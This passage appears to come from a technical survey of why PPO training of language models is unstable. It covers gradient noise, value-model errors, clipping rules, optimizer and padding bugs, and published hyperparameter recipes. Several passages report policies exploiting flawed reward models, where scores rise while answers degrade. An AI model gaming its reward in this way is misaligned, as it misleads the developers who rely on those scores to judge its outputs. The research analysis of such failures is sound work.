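Gradients also vanish later in training, once the policy solves a prompt every time. *SPEED-RL* (2025) notes that with pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient is exactly zero when the pass rate is 0% or 100%. Developers therefore often remove such prompts. When successes are rare, the signal is weak compared with the noise. *h1* (2025) calculates that on long tasks, the squared signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the number of samples times the success rate. For the same ratio, a success rate of 1% would require about ten times as many samples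 as a rate of 10%.

### How much a strong starting model helps

The noise may matter less in RLHF than in classic reinforcement learning. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that earlier reports of high variance came from models with random or weak starting weights. A model that has gone through pretraining and SFT puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its samples vary much less.

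The softmax formula supports this. The average squared length of the vector $\mathbf{1}[k=a]-p_k$, taken over all logits, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[\sum_k\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-p_k\big)^2\right]=1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

This is close to 1 when the model chooses at random from a large vocabulary, 0.5 when it chooses between two equally likely tokens, and only 0.02 when one of two tokens has a probability of 0.99. If 90 of the irrelevant tokens in the 100-token example were this predictable, the noise would fall from ten times the signal to about 3.5 times.

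The policy can also learn less from tokens it predicts confidently. According to *SRFT* (2025), reinforcement learning mainly changes tokens the model is uncertain about, and cutting the gradients on the others left performance about the same. Starting from a strong model therefore removes a lot of noise from positions that matter little, but noise remains at the uncertain positions, where most of the learning happens.

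Ahmadian's team tested their argument by varying the GAE parameter $\lambda$ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, which gives the noisiest but least biased advantages, and it fell with each reduction in $\lambda$. In these runs, the added bias therefore hurt more than the reduced noise helped. This doesn't prove the noise was small, because an inaccurate value model could produce the same result.

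Noise still affected results when *GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined SFT and GRPO in every update of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The method estimated the noise in both gradients during training and gave SFT more weight when the reinforcement learning signal became noisier. It reached 65.8% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with 62.1% for a fixed mixture. A fuller version scored 67.2%, but accuracy fell to 65.5% when its estimate of reinforcement learning noise was replaced with a constant. These figures are averages over three seeds.

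Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, estimated how noisy the gradient is in practice. Doubling the batch should shrink a gradient that is almost entirely noise by 29%, and should not shrink one that is all signal. They trained a Tencent model with PPO on mathematics, science and logic problems. Between 256 and 2,048 answers per update, each doubling reduced the size of the policy's gradient by about 28%. The next doubling, to 4,096, reduced it by only 9.5%. GRPO showed a similar pattern on a 30-billion-parameter model. Noise therefore seems to have dominated at most of the batch sizes they tested, even though the starting models were strong. However, gradient size is an indirect measure of noise, and they did not run SFT for comparison.

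Gradient noise also makes the best learning rate depend on the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a larger step. Li and colleagues got similar learning per answer by raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the GRPO batch but kept the old learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy.

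## What do the value model and the clipped update add to the difficulty?

PPO has two defences against noisy gradients, the value model and the clipped update, but both can fail in ways of their own.

### A moving target

The value model predicts how much reward the current policy will earn from a given point in an answer, so the correct prediction changes as the policy learns, whereas SFT's targets stay fixed. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the policy's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 60%, the correct value for the prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A value model that still predicts 0.2 makes the average answer look 0.4 better than expected.

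Many recipes therefore give the value model a higher learning rate than the policy. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a version of PPO from ByteDance, doubles the rate so that the value model can keep up with the policy. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) uses five times the policy's rate, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) use 18 times in *OpenRLHF*, an open-source training library. A higher rate also makes the value model's predictions depend more on random variation in the latest batch. The higher rate didn't help Lin's team, whose value loss rose sharply when their runs collapsed.

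### How λ passes errors on

The GAE parameter $\lambda$ determines how much the value model's errors matter. With $\gamma = 1$, a single reward $r$ at the end and no KL penalty, the value model's training target at token $t$ works out to

$$\hat{R}_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t}\,r,$$

and the advantage is this target minus $V(s_t)$. The target is a weighted average of the actual reward and the value model's own predictions for later tokens.

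In a 100-token answer with $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.006. The value model's predictions make up the other 99.4% of the target. The weight depends heavily on the length of the answer:

| Answer length in tokens | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
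| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

When $\lambda = 1$, the target is the reward the answer received, as in ordinary supervised learning. An error in $V(s_t)$ then adds noise to the advantage but does not bias the average gradient. The drawback is the noise described earlier, because the final reward affects the advantage of every token, even those that made no difference to the outcome. A perfect value model with $\lambda = 0$ would give those tokens an advantage of zero.

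### Where the value model starts

Developers usually start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which already produces a score. Huang and colleagues recommend this because it can improve the policy's first gradients and reduce the policy's drift. But the reward model learned to score only finished answers, and its outputs at earlier tokens are often too low. In one of their examples, most of these outputs are negative.

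The value model can start as a copy of the reward model or as the SFT model with a new output layer. When the InternLM2 developers compared the two, the copy of the reward model had a larger loss in the first few iterations, but after about 20 it had a consistently lower loss and led to higher rewards. Zheng and colleagues found that both starting points converged to similar results in dialogue training.

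The low early scores did much more damage when answers contained long written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, the answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

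Yuan's team traced this to the value model's predictions, which rose steadily along each answer. Suppose the value model predicts −1 before the first token of a 100-token answer, its prediction rises by 0.02 at each later token, and the answer earns a reward of 1. Every error term is then 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.95$, these add up to an advantage of 0.40 at the first token but only 0.02 at the last. PPO therefore favours early tokens over late ones, regardless of their content.

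This explanation is incomplete, because an error that is the same for every possible next token cancels out of the average gradient. The bias can shorten answers only if it also differs between tokens that end an answer and tokens that continue it. The stronger evidence is that answers stopped collapsing in length once Yuan's team corrected the value model's starting point.

They corrected it by pretraining the value model. Before starting PPO, they froze the policy, had it generate answers, and trained the value model on the actual rewards with $\lambda = 1$. During PPO, they also used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with at most about 8,000 tokens of context.

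| Method | Accuracy on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 |
| Value pretraining, without separate λ | 29.4 |
| Value pretraining and separate λ | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, is larger partly because the second figure comes from runs with twice the context length.

The policy's $\lambda$ worked well only in a fairly narrow range. With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The accuracy and the science test score at 1 both match the row without separate $\lambda$, so that row probably used 1 for both the policy and the value model. If so, it shows how much noisy advantages hurt the policy, but not what happens when the value model learns from targets that contain almost none of the reward.

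Pretraining the value model also adds a setting to tune, the number of pretraining steps. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value model began to overfit after 100 pretraining steps, but with only one result per setting, the drop from 100 to 150 could be chance. Zheng's team had already found in 2023 that pretraining the value model made early PPO training steadier, and the InternLM2 developers pretrained theirs for 50 iterations.

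*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) proposes training a value model once, directly on the human preference data, with no separate reward model. It argues that a value model trained on a fixed reward model's scores gets no human feedback beyond the original preferences. However, PPO's value model also learns from new answers how the current policy tends to finish a partial answer, and a model trained only once would miss changes in that behavior.

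*VAPO* keeps Yuan's two changes and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weight of later error terms then fades over about 5% of the answer, or 50 and 500 tokens respectively. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token, so the policy depends on the value model to carry information about the reward back to the start.

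### Good fit, poor advice

A value model can predict rewards well overall and still be poor at identifying the best next step. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested a value model during PPO training on mathematics. Its predictions explained 70–90% of the variation in rewards, normally a good fit. They also sampled five next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the value model was hardly better than chance at picking the best step.

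The two results are compatible. A value model can explain most of the variation in rewards by recognising which problems are easy, but PPO's advantages depend on small differences between steps in the same solution. The value model's errors also grew toward the end of each solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memory there.

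To isolate the effect of the value model's errors, one experiment replaced its predictions with averages over nine sampled continuations and kept every other PPO setting. A 7-billion-parameter model then reached standard PPO's best accuracy in about a third as many updates, even though the settings had been tuned for standard PPO.

Some of this difficulty remains even when the target doesn't move. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for each size and repeated each training run with ten seeds. The average error was about the same at every size, and errors varied sharply between seeds.

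Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary value model can't do enough computation in a single pass to evaluate a partial solution, and they propose one that generates written reasoning before outputting a number. Their theory covers the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't prove that typical mathematics problems exceed the limit. They also adopted value pretraining and $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets, but found that these were not enough for it to learn well.

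### What clipping does and doesn't limit

Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so the permitted change depends on how likely the token already was. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with a clip range of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never restricts its rise.

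A good but unlikely token therefore needs many batches to become common. Even if every batch contained it and raised its probability to the clipping limit, the probability would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Likely tokens don't have this delay, and the policy's entropy can fall quickly as the policy concentrates on them. In early runs with GRPO, which uses the same clipping rule, the DAPO team found that the sampled answers to some prompts were nearly identical.

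The opposite problem occurs when a likely token becomes less likely. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two changes:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Is the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Yes |

Clipping would stop the first change long before it was complete, but it would permit the second, which moves 19 times as much probability.

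Clipping also doesn't limit the total change in the policy, because it applies only to the tokens that the policy sampled, and the small changes it allows can add up from batch to batch. RLHF uses the KL penalty to limit the total change.

Long answers make this problem worse. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every ratio is well inside the clip range, but the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Qi's team derived a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward $J$:

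$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\; L-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $L$ is the improvement estimated from the old policy's answers, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $T$ is the maximum answer length. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation divergence at any position, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. To keep the same guarantee for answers ten times as long, the policy could change only about a tenth as much at each position, but a fixed clip range doesn't shrink as answers get longer. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict when a real run will fail.

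### Several updates on one batch

PPO makes several updates with each batch because generating answers is slow, taking about 80% of the training time in a test by Hu and colleagues. Their recipe samples 1,024 answers and trains on them in groups of 128, which gives eight updates. It uses each answer only once, but by the eighth update the policy has changed seven times since it generated the answers. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch.

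The advantages also become outdated, because the code usually calculates them once, before the first update. Later updates can therefore keep lowering a token's probability after the first few have already made it rare enough. With more updates per batch, more tokens also reach their clip limits and stop contributing to the gradient, as happened when Le Roux's team trained PPO on a fixed set of answers.

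Old data did less harm in another test. Zheng's team fixed PPO's old policy to the reference model for an entire run, which they treated as equivalent to never discarding old data. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding a KL penalty made training more stable but reduced final performance. They still recommended keeping only a small store of past answers.

The number of updates per batch, the learning rate and the clip range all affect how far the policy can move before it generates new answers. A learning rate that works with one update per batch may be too high with 16. A narrower clip range can partly compensate, but it has no effect on the first update and restricts rare tokens more than common ones.

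### Newer limits

The simplest change to clipping is to set the upper and lower limits separately. *DAPO* raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher, and kept the lower limit at 0.8. In the earlier example, the token's probability could then rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. Entropy stayed higher, and accuracy on AIME rose from 36% to 38%.

The two limits affect exploration in opposite ways. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. The experiments in *BAPO* fit this pattern, since raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, while loosening the lower limit reduced performance and made entropy collapse faster. A developer who changes the clip range to make updates safer therefore also changes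 how varied the policy's answers are.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that Clip-Higher's effect on entropy differed between models, and noted that developers had no clear guidance on how high to set the upper clipping limit. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse but didn't prevent it.

In DPPO, Qi's team replaced the ratio test with a direct limit on divergence. The simplest version stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a threshold $\delta$. If $\delta$ were 0.1, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.11, while one at 0.99 could fall only to 0.89.

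They also looked for the updates that cause collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without clipping on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least some of the time, and the run collapsed. Small differences between the sampling and training software contributed to this. Training stayed stable when they blocked only the updates that had a negative advantage and had already lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5, which made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 let too many through, and the run still collapsed.

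This shows that a few extreme updates can ruin a run, but it isn't evidence against ordinary clipping. A fall in probability of 0.5 or more always brings the ratio to 0.5 or below, so the usual lower limit of 0.8 would have blocked the same updates. Larger runs provide better evidence for DPPO. In those, it learned faster and was more stable than GRPO with Clip-Higher. It also reached higher rewards than GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model. None of these comparisons used PPO with a value model.

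Qi and colleagues also removed the clip limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but entropy later collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best, a result that testing one limit at a time would have missed.

DPPO replaces the clip range with a threshold that developers still have to choose. *BandPO* (2026) takes a similar approach, converting a divergence limit into a clip range that depends on each token's probability. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position in an answer.

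### Settings that interact

ByteDance's tests of VAPO show how strongly PPO's settings depend on one another. Standard PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024 and the full recipe, with seven changes, scored 60. The team then removed one change at a time:

| Change removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Separate λ for the value model and the policy | 33 | 27 |
| λ adjusted to answer length | 45 | 15 |
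| Higher upper clip limit | 46 | 14 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 | 7 |
| Extra supervised loss on correct answers | 54 | 6 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 | 5 |

The losses from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, although all seven together raised the score by only 55. Without value pretraining, the other six raised it from 5 to 11, so a team that tried them first could easily have concluded that none of them worked. The higher clip limit added 14 points here but only 2 in DAPO, which has no value model.

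The best $\lambda$ also depends on the value model. In the dialogue runs by Ahmadian's team, PPO did best with $\lambda = 1$. In Yuan's experiments, which used a pretrained value model and much longer answers, $\lambda = 1$ was the worst of the four values tried for the policy. A team that chose $\lambda$ before improving its value model might keep a setting that no longer suited the new one.

Kazemnejad's team therefore searched over several PPO settings, including the KL coefficient, batch size, minibatch size, $\lambda$ and the number of passes over each batch, before comparing PPO with their own method. Results can be repeatable when the choices are well matched. VAPO, for example, reached a peak score of 60 or 61 in each of three runs, with no crashes.

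## Which implementation details decide whether PPO works?

Two teams can use the same PPO settings and get different results, because the equations leave dozens of small choices to the programmer. Lambert notes that popular open-source RLHF tools differ widely in these choices. OpenAI's official PPO code has several versions, some of which could produce different results from the original paper, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). Engstrom's team had shown how much these choices matter for simulated robots. If they matter as much for language models, some of the failures in the sweeps described earlier may come from the code rather than PPO itself.

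### Twelve runs without tuning

Huang and colleagues (2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. OpenAI had tuned the hyperparameters separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. Huang's team did no tuning and used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four seeds, and published all 12 PPO runs, including the failures.

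GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO's summaries were generally longer than SFT's, which could have swayed the judge, but PPO's still did better when the team compared summaries of similar length.

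Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries were strings of words without spaces. Yet both runs scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other runs of that size. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the increase in the reward model's scores more than offset this.

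PPO therefore worked as intended in these runs. A poor reward model is the more likely cause of the problem, and careful implementation did not prevent it. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger two.

A year earlier, the same lead author had less success with summarization. In a blog post from October 2023, Huang and colleagues closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code on two tasks, writing with positive sentiment and writing descriptively. They left out summarization because they found training slow and "brittle". One run took almost four days, cost about $3,000, and produced poor summaries even though the reward went up. The later success suggests that the task itself was not the problem, but the team had also changed the models, the hardware and the OpenAI code they were following, so the success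 can't be attributed to any single fix.

### Mistakes that don't stop the program

Many of the details on Huang's list are easy to get wrong without noticing, because the program keeps running and the reward may even rise.

One example is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two passes over the same answer give different probabilities. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and dropout changes this to 0.13 at the first gradient step. The probability ratio is then 1.3, although no weights have changed yet. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, warns that dropout could cause every ratio to be clipped, leaving no gradient. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because a policy identical to the reference model would seem to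 have drifted from it. Both teams therefore turn dropout off.

Padding can cause a different problem. Answers in a batch must have the same length, so the code fills the shorter ones with a padding token and ignores that token in the loss. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding. The code also ignores the real end-of-text tokens as a result, and the SFT model never learns to stop. If PPO starts from such a model, nearly every answer runs to the length limit and gets the same fixed score for being unfinished, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

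The code must also read the reward at the right token. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model's output is 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Their code reads the output at the token just before the first padding token. If padding and end-of-text were the same token, the code would treat the end-of-text token as padding and return 0.24. The mistake matters most when the reward model was trained to give its score at a different position from the one PPO reads.

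The fixed score of −1 for unfinished answers is sometimes too high to work as a penalty. One of the Huang team's SFT summaries scored −3.4 under the largest reward model, so a policy trained with that model could have raised its reward by leaving the same summary unfinished. *Tulu 3* scores unfinished answers at −10 instead.

The code must also calculate log-probabilities at the same temperature the policy uses for sampling. If the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7, for example, the code must divide the logits by 0.7 first. Otherwise it might record a probability of 0.73 for a token that the policy sampled with a probability of 0.81. In an informal test for the 2023 blog post, leaving out this division made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and hurt performance.

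### Two optimizers with the same name

The most surprising detail in the 2023 blog post concerns the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by a number close to zero. OpenAI's original code used the TensorFlow software library, where this constant stays the same throughout training. In PyTorch, the library most researchers now use, the equivalent constant at update $t$ is

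$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1-0.999^t},$$

which is only 3% of $\varepsilon$ at the first update and grows toward $\varepsilon$ later. Early updates are therefore larger in PyTorch, especially for weights with small gradients. If a weight's gradient is always 10⁻⁵ and $\varepsilon$ is also 10⁻⁵, the first update is half the learning rate in PyTorch and 3% of it in TensorFlow.

Huang's team measured the effect by training with each version on the same recorded answers and rewards. The table shows how far the policy had moved after the first two epochs.

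| Measure | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The last column shows that the formula caused the difference, not another feature of PyTorch. Final performance was about the same on GPT-2. On the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much bigger spikes in KL divergence, up to 17.5 with one seed. A team that copied OpenAI's learning rate and $\varepsilon$ could therefore still get more aggressive updates. But the difference isn't always decisive. The 2024 paper doesn't list any correction for it, and its largest models trained well.

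### Whitening and answer length

Whitening rescales a set of numbers to a standard deviation of 1. OpenAI's code whitens the rewards in each minibatch but then adds their mean back:

$$\tilde{R}_t=\frac{R_t-\mu}{s}+\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the token rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this whitening step. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the models trained with whitening less often, but those summaries were also shorter. At equal lengths, the two sets of models performed about the same.

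The formula may explain why the summaries became shorter. Suppose every answer has 30 tokens and earns a reward of 3 at the last token and 0 at the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.54, so the formula changes the final reward to 5.5 and every other reward to −0.09. If the code whitens only real tokens and not padding, each additional token lowers the policy's total reward by 0.09. Whitening, which is meant to stabilise training, would then also penalise length. If the average score were negative, it could instead reward longer answers. Huang's team did not test this explanation.

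This is the only detail in the PPO stage that the paper tests by removing it. The paper explains why the others matter, and some of those explanations are close to certain, but it doesn't measure how much damage getting each detail wrong would do.

### What collapse looked like in PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues tested more components directly. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO, and its answers got worse. The reward kept rising and the training losses converged, but human evaluators and GPT-4 did not rate the higher-scoring answers as better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated and kept using them.

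Three other measures indicated the collapse more clearly. The collapsed model's answers were longer, its KL divergence from the SFT model had grown, and its perplexity was lower, meaning the policy assigned very high probability to its own wording. The reward distribution also developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

The reward was a poor warning sign because it came from the model the policy was exploiting. The value model's loss was no better, since it measures how well the value model predicts the same flawed reward. Perplexity, length and KL divergence don't depend on the reward model. Huang's failed runs fit this pattern, with a high reward and a KL divergence of 50 or more.

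These signals need interpretation. Early in training, length and perplexity changed in a similar way under all the methods Zheng's team compared, including those that stayed stable. The paper gives no threshold for stopping a run and no false-alarm rate for the signals.

Zheng's team then changed one component at a time and combined the most useful ones in a recipe called PPO-max.

| Component | Result | Part of PPO-max? |
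|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Same pattern as plain PPO | No |
| Normalising and capping rewards | Steadier, but a cap of 0.3 seemed only to delay collapse | Yes |
| Normalising and capping advantages | Similar benefit, but the cap was harder to choose | No |
| KL penalty | Lasting stability | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Lasting stability, but only with a carefully chosen threshold | No |
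| Changing PPO's clip range | Little effect | No |
| Limiting the overall size of the gradient | No clear difference | Yes |
| Pretraining the value model | Steadier start | Yes |

PPO-max also caps changes in the value model's predictions, reuses few old answers and adds a pretraining loss to preserve the model's earlier skills. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, human raters preferred the PPO-max model's answer in 62% of cases and the SFT model's in 5%.

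Experiments with the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices, support PPO's reputation for sensitivity. Changing the bonus's threshold by only 10% made training fail, so Zheng's team recommended the KL penalty instead.

Restricting the advantages and the value loss together also caused conflicts, so the team advised against combining several ways of rescaling scores. Reward scaling did not help in this study, although it had a large effect in Engstrom's robot experiments.

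Most of these results are single training curves on a subset of the data, and Zheng's team stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare methods. They also say they aimed more for stability than for the best final performance.

### Three changes to a weak baseline

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much three changes to PPO improved results. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and CodeLlama 34B for programming problems. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that they did not use in training. The programming scores are the share of problems with at least one correct answer in five attempts on APPS and in 1,000 attempts on CodeContest. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

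| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, interview (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + Advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + Large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + Moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

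The three changes decided whether PPO helped or harmed the programming model. Without them, it scored less than half as high on introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. On dialogue, however, the baseline without them achieved 94% of the full recipe's improvement over SFT. Dialogue was the only one of these tasks with a reward model trained on human preferences. On the programming tasks, the reward came from running the code, so the largest effects in the table are not from RLHF in the strict sense.

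Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but in their table advantage normalisation adds more in every programming column. On introductory problems it adds 20 points, compared with 4 for the larger batch. These gains may depend on the order in which the two changes were added, since they never tested a large batch without advantage normalisation.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the mean, which corrects for a value model that is too pessimistic or too optimistic overall, and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the updates at a similar scale from batch to batch. The code has to calculate both statistics over enough answers. If each processor normalised its own eight answers and all eight were good, some would still get negative advantages. In OpenRLHF, Hu and colleagues therefore calculate them across all processors.

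Normalisation has a drawback late in training. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports much better results with it on models of 7 and 29 billion parameters, followed by a gradual deterioration. The gradient stayed about the same size throughout training, even though the real differences between a policy's answers should shrink as it approaches its best performance. Dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies whatever noise remains.

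A larger batch averages out more of the gradient noise. Xu's team found that each increase in batch size improved a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama's scores at all three difficulty levels.

The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy. After each update, the code sets

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow \mu\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\mu)\,\theta,$$

where $\mu$ is slightly below 1 and, unlike in the whitening formula, is a fixed setting. If $\mu$ were 0.99, the original SFT weights would make up only 37% of the reference model after 100 updates. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually go. This helped most on difficult programming problems, where a good policy may have to move far from the SFT model.

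With all three changes, PPO also became less dependent on the KL coefficient. The dialogue score was 0.705 without a KL penalty, 0.720 at $\beta = 0.05$, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. In Mukobi's sweep, by contrast, PPO did not improve on the starting model unless $\beta$ was above 0.1. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and reward scales. Xu's team also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, which would hide a collapse near the end.

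### Comparing published recipes

The four teams' settings differ considerably, although all of them report PPO models that beat their SFT models.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Value-model learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
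| Answers sampled per batch | 512 | 128 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Answers per gradient step | 512 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 (example script) | 0.1 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.9 | Not stated | 1 |

The policy's learning rate varies 20-fold between teams. Hu's team gave the value model a much higher rate than the policy, while Xu's team gave it half the policy's rate. Batch size may explain part of the spread. By the square-root rule described earlier, Zheng's rate for 32 answers per step corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 512 answers, which is close to Huang's rate. But batch size can't explain why Hu and Xu chose such different rates, since both trained Llama 2 7B with 128 answers per step.

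PPO may therefore tolerate a wide range of learning rates when the other choices fit, but the recipes aren't interchangeable. Besides the reward scale, which affects $\beta$, teams may differ in their version of Adam and in whether they normalise advantages, and both affect the best learning rate. Copying a single number from one column into another could produce a combination that no one has tested.

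### What SFT needs from the list

SFT shares only a few of these details. It needs sensible truncation of long prompts and a separate padding token, or some other way to keep the end-of-text token in the loss. Its results can also depend on the optimizer's formula, as they did when BERT's optimizer omitted bias correction. Dropout does no comparable harm in SFT, which doesn't compare probabilities from two passes. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off during SFT only for consistency.

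The details about rewards, advantages, probability ratios, value models and sampling temperature don't apply to SFT training. Mistakes in SFT are also easier to find. If a model never stops writing, the fault is visible in its first few answers, whereas a reward read one token too early still looks plausible. SFT mistakes that go unnoticed carry over into PPO.

### Bugs or a fragile method?

Some of PPO's reputation for instability probably comes from faulty or incomplete code. Xu's weak baseline was built on DeepSpeed-Chat, a library that Hu and colleagues list as lacking the usual PPO refinements. They list TRL, which both Lin's and Mukobi's teams used, as having those refinements. But they also say that TRL merges the policy and value models to save memory, which can reduce performance and makes it impossible to start the value model from the reward model. Hu's team was promoting a competing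 library, and nobody reran the failed sweeps with better code.

Needing to get more than 20 details right makes PPO fragile for a team that writes its own code, since the mistakes are hard to spot and a single run can take days. The charge of fragility is less convincing for a team that uses a well-tested library, because turning off dropout, keeping padding separate and reading the reward at the right token each have one correct implementation, which a programmer can build in once for every later run.

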